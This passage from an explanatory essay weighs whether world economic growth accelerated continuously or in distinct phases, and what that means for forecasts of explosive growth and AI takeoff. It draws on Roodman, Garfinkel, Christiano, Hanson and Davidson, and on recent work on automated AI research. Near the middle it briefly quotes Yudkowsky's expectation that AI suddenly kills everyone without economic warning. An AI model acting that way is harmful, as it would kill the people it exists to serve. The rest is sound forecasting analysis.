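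An economy's growth can accelerate because its two sectors grow at different rates, for example if farming makes up 95% of the economy and grows at 0.1% a year, while industry makes up 5% and grows at 3%.

| | Industry's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 0.25% a year |
| After 100 years | 48% | 1.5% a year |
| After 200 years | 94% | 2.8% a year |

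Total growth rises more than tenfold even though each sector grows at a constant rate. The economic historian Anton Howes similarly commented under Garfinkel's post that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might have had a negligible effect on total output, because most of the economy was agricultural. A sudden change in total growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that invention suddenly sped up.

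These models show that a phase transition is possible, but not that one happened, and Garfinkel does not endorse any particular model. Roodman complains that he has seen no simple theory of repeated episodes. Such a theory would consist of a few equations in which the economy's current state determines its next change, and it would produce growth in bursts. Taken literally, Hanson's sum of exponentials implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago. Two-sector models avoid this problem, but they usually explain only one transition and assume the second sector from the start.

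### Testing Kremer's theory by its parameters

Garfinkel also reports that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if more recent data supply the value of a "key model parameter". His summary does not name the parameter. It is probably φ in the general version of the model, which he gives in a comment with different letters:

dA/dt = a × P^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, P is population and a is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. λ is lower if people duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ determines how existing technology affects further progress. It is 1 in Kremer's simple model and 0 in the variant Charles Jones suggested, where each invention adds a fixed absolute amount. When φ is negative, the absolute gains shrink as technology advances.

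Three steps lead from this equation to B.

1. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, a × P^λ × A^(φ−1).
2. As in Kremer's simple model, income per person stays constant. If land's share of output is 1/3, A is therefore proportional to P^(1/3).
3. Substituting for A makes the growth rates of technology and population proportional to P^(λ − (1−φ)/3).

The result is B = λ − (1−φ)/3. With λ = 1, growth is hyperbolic only if φ is above −2.

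Modern estimates of φ are low. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort is rising substantially while each researcher's productivity falls sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Roodman calculates that one of their estimates corresponds to φ = −2.1. He gets about −3 when he measures research by spending instead of by the number of researchers.

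The table gives B for each value of φ, with λ = 1.

| φ | Basis | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same percentage gain each year | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Same absolute gain each year | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| −2.1 | Bloom and colleagues, counting researchers | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| −3 | Roodman's version, counting spending | −0.33 | 0.60 |

At φ = −2.1 and a land share of 1/3, B is almost exactly 0, so Kremer's model predicts nearly exponential growth before industry. This matches Garfinkel's cautious wording, but the result is sensitive to the parameter values. Lowering land's share from 1/3 to 0.3 raises B to 0.07, while lowering λ to 0.75 reduces it to −0.28.

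Ideas can also become harder to find without ending hyperbolic growth. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Annual yield growth therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%, which Bloom and colleagues would count as ideas getting harder to find. But a constant absolute gain from constant research means φ = 0, and B is still about 0.67.

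It is also unclear whether figures from modern laboratories apply to ancient farmers. If they don't, the test is weaker evidence, but the process that generates ideas has then changed, which counts somewhat against the view that growth followed the same dynamics throughout. Roodman works backward from his own estimate of B and gets a long-run φ of about 0.2. That calculation assumes the long-run acceleration that Garfinkel questions, so it isn't an independent check.

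Roodman's main answer is that growth can accelerate despite much steeper diminishing returns if people reinvest output in every input they can expand. In his illustrative model, better technology raises output, and the extra output supports more people, machines, education and research. Natural resources are the only fixed input, with a share of 1/10. A constant level of output is then unstable as long as φ is above −9, a threshold far below the modern estimates of φ.

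Replacing 1/3 with 1/10 in the formula for B gives the same threshold of −9. Roodman's margin is therefore wide mainly because he gives fixed resources so little weight. A weight of 1/10 may suit an industrial economy, but land mattered far more in farming economies. His answer is therefore better evidence for acceleration in modern times than for acceleration before 1700, the period in dispute.

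### Simplicity and the data after 1500

Christiano thinks continuous acceleration is the better starting assumption. A model with three separate exponentials has more parameters than Roodman's. Each parameter could take many values, so any particular version of the model starts out less probable and has to fit the data better to make up for it. He also suspects that people take separate modes seriously mainly because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were distinct events. In his view, Garfinkel can't rely on that folk sense while dismissing population figures that rest on similar guesswork.

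Garfinkel called this a fair point, but he still thought that historians' accounts, the differences between premodern and modern economies, and the variation among countries today should together count for at least as much as simplicity. He added that when something's growth rate has recently risen, a hyperbola will often be the simplest acceptable fit, but he expects that more often than not there was just a phase change.

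The better-recorded centuries seem to support Christiano's view. He argued that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly, and that growth clearly accelerated continuously in the only period for which Garfinkel considered the data reliable. Hanson's plain sum of exponentials had the same problem.

Garfinkel replied that a phase transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, particularly while new methods spread unevenly around the world. He did not consider the data after 1500 especially reliable either. Most regional population figures were still guesses, and as he recalled, even in the 1970s estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The Columbian exchange also gave growth an unusual boost at the start of the period. These replies keep a phase transition possible, but a transition that can last several centuries and follow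 almost any growth pattern is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration.

They also disagreed about what a long list of causes implies. Garfinkel had named seven features of premodern farming economies, including slow transport, widespread poverty, missing financial and political institutions, and the near absence of scientific research. Christiano objected that if these features change at different times, their combined effect is gradual, so a sudden break requires some reason for them to change together.

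Garfinkel answered that, whatever the reason, the listed changes did apparently happen within the same few centuries, and that they probably influenced one another. In Allen's account, for example, trade raises wages, higher wages encourage the use of machines, and commercial work spreads literacy. Christiano replied that the list could not make a break more likely in advance, because whether the changes came together was the point in dispute. He is right about the list alone. A causal chain like Allen's is a better argument for a break, although one that unfolds over centuries could also produce a fairly smooth acceleration.

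Roodman's own model gives the phase transition view some support, since it underpredicted output in 1820, 1870 and 1913. He gives the 1820 level a p-value of about 0.1, meaning that if the model were right, a result at least that extreme would occur about one time in ten. This alone would not meet the usual 0.05 standard for rejecting a model. Roodman still concluded that, within his model, the apparent bursts of growth could not be just noise around a simple long-run acceleration. He mostly agreed with Christiano but put significant weight on such episodes being entirely in the past.

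## What the dispute changes for forecasts of explosive growth and AI takeoff

The two readings of the past differ more over when growth might accelerate again than over whether it could. Many of the forecasts concern explosive growth, which Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines as growth in gross world product above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, output would double every 2.6 years. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics gave any strong reason to rule out an AI takeoff this century. A takeoff is the transition from AI that modestly affects the economy to AI that transforms it.

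### The dates the models give

Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the futures that Roodman's model generates from 2019 onward. Davidson reads the model as giving a 50% chance that growth passes 30% by 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Roodman posted the paper on a preprint server in May 2026, but the text dates from June 2020 and the data end in 2019.

The forecast date depends on the data used. Two other versions of the GWP series give 2041 and 2060, and a fit to population alone gives 2175. When Roodman ends his preferred series in 2000, the median is 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of ordinary growth delays the median by sixteen years, to 2047.

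The forecast comes so early because the model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy. Larger economies grew faster in most of the long-run data, so such models imply that GWP should already be growing at about 7% a year. It grew at about 3.5% a year in the two decades before Davidson's report. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The table applies the growth equation to each of these rates, with B = 0.55 and no random shocks.

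| Starting growth rate | 30% growth | Infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 7% in 2020, as the model implies | 2040 | 2046 |
| 3.5% in 2020, the recent average | 2066 | 2072 |
| 3.1% in 2026, the IMF's forecast | 2079 | 2085 |

Davidson corrects Roodman's model by keeping the acceleration but starting it from 3.5% growth, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years. He puts more weight on this version than on the original.

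Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output could surge or collapse. In one of his simulations, growth takes off until economic activity exhausts natural resources, and output then falls to zero.

Hanson forecasts a new growth mode instead. If the next jump in the growth rate resembles earlier ones, his preferred model gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year. His four-term model gives a much wider range of doubling times, from 18 days to four years. A four-year doubling time is growth of 19% a year, below Davidson's threshold.

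Hanson dates the jump by assuming that output will double as many times under industry as it did under an earlier mode. The four-term model then gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if he counts the growth of animal brains as a mode. The preferred model gives 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. He concludes only that the jump may come within a century. Because there are so few earlier transitions, the forecast is a guess about what would happen if history were regular.

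Von Foerster's doomsday, 13 November 2026, has also passed. World population is above 8 billion (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). It was growing at about 1% a year when Roodman wrote in 2020, which would double it in 70 years. Von Foerster's formula implied that it would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

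The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Population growth had peaked in 1968, so the total stayed near the curve for about 25 years after growth began to slow. A good fit to the level of population or output is therefore weak evidence that the process that produced the curve is still operating.

### The odds of another jump

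Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than people might otherwise suppose. But in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he also considers the possibility that growth came in episodes, with the growth rate jumping once with farming and again with industry. He says someone who knew only that should put the odds of at least one more jump above 50%. Extrapolating a hyperbola would give a higher figure, but he does not regard his own as low.

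These odds don't cover a specific period, as a forecast for this century must. The probability for the century depends heavily on what the forecaster counts. As a rough illustration, a forecaster could count the two jumps as falling within the 12,000 years of Roodman's GWP series.

- If a jump is equally likely in every year, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1%.
- If a jump is equally likely in every doubling of output, the chance is about a third. Output doubled between 15 and 16 times in Roodman's series, and at 3.1% a year it will double about three more times by 2100.

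Christiano favours something like the second method. He thinks accelerations arrive on a timescale set roughly by the current growth rate, so each doubling of output carries a significant chance of one. Two past accelerations are too few to show which method is right, yet the choice changes the forecast about thirtyfold. The choice of method therefore matters more than whether growth sped up slightly between the first farmers and 1700.

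Roodman adds that a series of growth modes may still lead to a singularity. If the next mode doubles output in days or weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Growth would accelerate without limit across the chain, even though it is exponential within each mode. But this assumes the chain continues, and Hanson himself expects growth to reach fundamental limits at some point.

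A one-off change is also compatible with a slowdown. One commenter suggested that the stock of transformative inventions is finite and that people found most of them in the last 200 years. If so, growth will fade as the remaining ones run out. Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

Christiano's forecast from history is "maybe, maybe not", and he said this wouldn't change even if Garfinkel were right on every point they disputed. History matters to him mainly because it undermines the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. For anything more specific, he looks at what is happening in technology. Garfinkel's critique therefore weakens forecasts that take a date from the hyperbolic curve much more than it weakens the claim that growth could accelerate again.

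### How much warning the growth figures would give

If growth accelerates continuously, the acceleration will be visible early in gross world product (GWP). With B = 0.55, GWP growth would reach 6%, about twice today's rate, about 24 years before it reached 30%.

A new growth mode could stay hidden for longer, since in Hanson's model it starts out too small to notice. His example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took around a century to double in 1750, but its doubling time later fell to roughly 15 years.

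Christiano gives a similar example for AI, in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds ten. The next table shows the calculation, assuming everything else grows at 3% a year.

| Years before or after the sector reaches 10% of output | Total growth if it doubles every two years | Total growth if it doubles every year |
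|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| 2 years before | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| At 10% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| 2 years after | 9.7% | 31.6% |
| 4 years after | 13.9% | 62.4% |

Total growth takes about eleven years to climb from 6% to 30% if the sector doubles every two years, and about four years if it doubles every year. The sector grows at a constant rate throughout, so anyone who measured it separately would see the change coming much earlier.

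Christiano thought this scenario reasonably plausible but unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his definition. The automated sector would depend on the rest of the economy for things it couldn't make, and that would hold it back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects no economic warning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his main expectation that growth stays at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. On that view, neither reading of economic history helps predict how abrupt a takeoff will be.

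Davidson looked for early signs of explosive growth in narrower data. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests of whether information technology was leading the United States towards it. On data up to 2014, five pointed against it, and the other two suggested movement so slow that the explosion would come around 2100. But these tests cover broad categories. Davidson cites a market forecast that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would grow 42% a year from 2017 to 2023, which matches the two-year doubling time in the table. Many small industries grow that fast for a while without ever affecting overall economic growth. Davidson thought machine learning might be different because it could eventually automate a great deal of mental work.

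### The feedback AI could restore

The main economic argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on past growth having been hyperbolic. It relies on the feedback loop in Roodman's illustrative model, where output funds more people, more machines and better technology, which raise output again. If machines and workers both double, a country can duplicate every factory and produce twice as much, and any improvement in technology adds to that.

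Davidson argues that this loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Machines could still accumulate, but without more workers to use them, each new machine added less to output. If doubling the machines alone raises output by a third, for example, investment runs into diminishing returns and growth depends on better technology.

AI that could do all human work would restore the feedback loop, because output could pay for more AI systems, which would supply both labour and ideas. Davidson finds that many standard models predict explosive growth under this assumption, including models designed to explain the steady growth since 1900. In some, explosive growth requires only that machines can replace workers fairly easily. In others, automating a fixed set of tasks gives a temporary boost, and lasting acceleration requires automation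 to continue until it covers nearly all tasks.

He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it then causes explosive growth at more than a third. Together these put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%, and elsewhere in the report he says about 30%. Economists in a survey he cites were far more sceptical. Each thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, they had not been asked about advanced AI or shown the long-run data.

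Garfinkel's critique still weakens Davidson's case somewhat. A model can show that a feedback loop would cause acceleration, but history is the main evidence that such a loop has ever done so on a large scale. Davidson accepts that the evidence for feedback-loop theories would be weaker if growth did not accelerate between 5000 BCE and 1500. He also notes that most research on very long-run growth describes a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. He argues that anyone who rules out explosive growth on that basis would have to explain why such changes happened before but cannot happen again.

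Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's report, reached much the same view in *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes. He had used the past acceleration of growth to support his claim that this could be the most important century in history. If better data showed separate growth modes instead of continuous acceleration, he would need a new extrapolation to replace Roodman's, and his overall case would be somewhat weaker, but the theoretical argument about AI would still hold. He could also still answer the objection that growth has always been steady, though he thinks continuous acceleration provides a better answer.

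This is a fair account of the loss if AI can replace labour. Forecasters who doubt that it can have to rely more on the historical pattern, which Garfinkel disputes.

### Newer models and their bottlenecks

Recent work has moved the question from the whole economy to AI research, where the feedback might start. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in AI efficiency to population growth in models of the human economy, because greater efficiency lets the same computing power support more automated researchers. If AI systems became more capable but no more efficient, the number of automated researchers would stay fixed, and progress could not remain exponential.

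Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times the effective research workforce doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

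These estimates use recent data on AI, so doubts about ancient populations don't affect them. But they are uncertain, and they describe progress in AI, which may not turn into economic output at the same pace.

The conditions are also hard to meet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how shortages of human labour, computing power or data could slow the loop. For example, if AI can do only some research tasks, extra computing power becomes less useful as people struggle to keep up with the rest. Money could also be a limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the point at which further investment in AI stops paying off depends on the economic returns AI produces.

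Physical work may be the hardest to automate. In the model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing power if even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost.

A bottleneck of this kind limits the size of a boom but may not prevent one. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in every product, while the other 10% takes people as long as before. Output could then rise at most tenfold, however good AI became. That would still allow almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

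Forecasts of AI's effect on growth still differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* compares several. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI will add about 0.12% a year to output over a decade, while the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade.

### AI research and world output in 2026

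The feedback loop in AI research had not become self-sustaining by September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that productivity gains from automated research are below the level needed, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

World output shows no acceleration. The IMF forecasts 3.1% growth for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The IMF sees an effect from AI, but so far it comes from spending on chips and data centres. It is not yet clear whether AI will also raise productivity.

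Slow growth in total output doesn't rule out very fast growth in a small part of it, as Christiano's example shows. Faster AI research would take even longer to show up in output figures, because it first has to produce better AI, which businesses then have to put to use.
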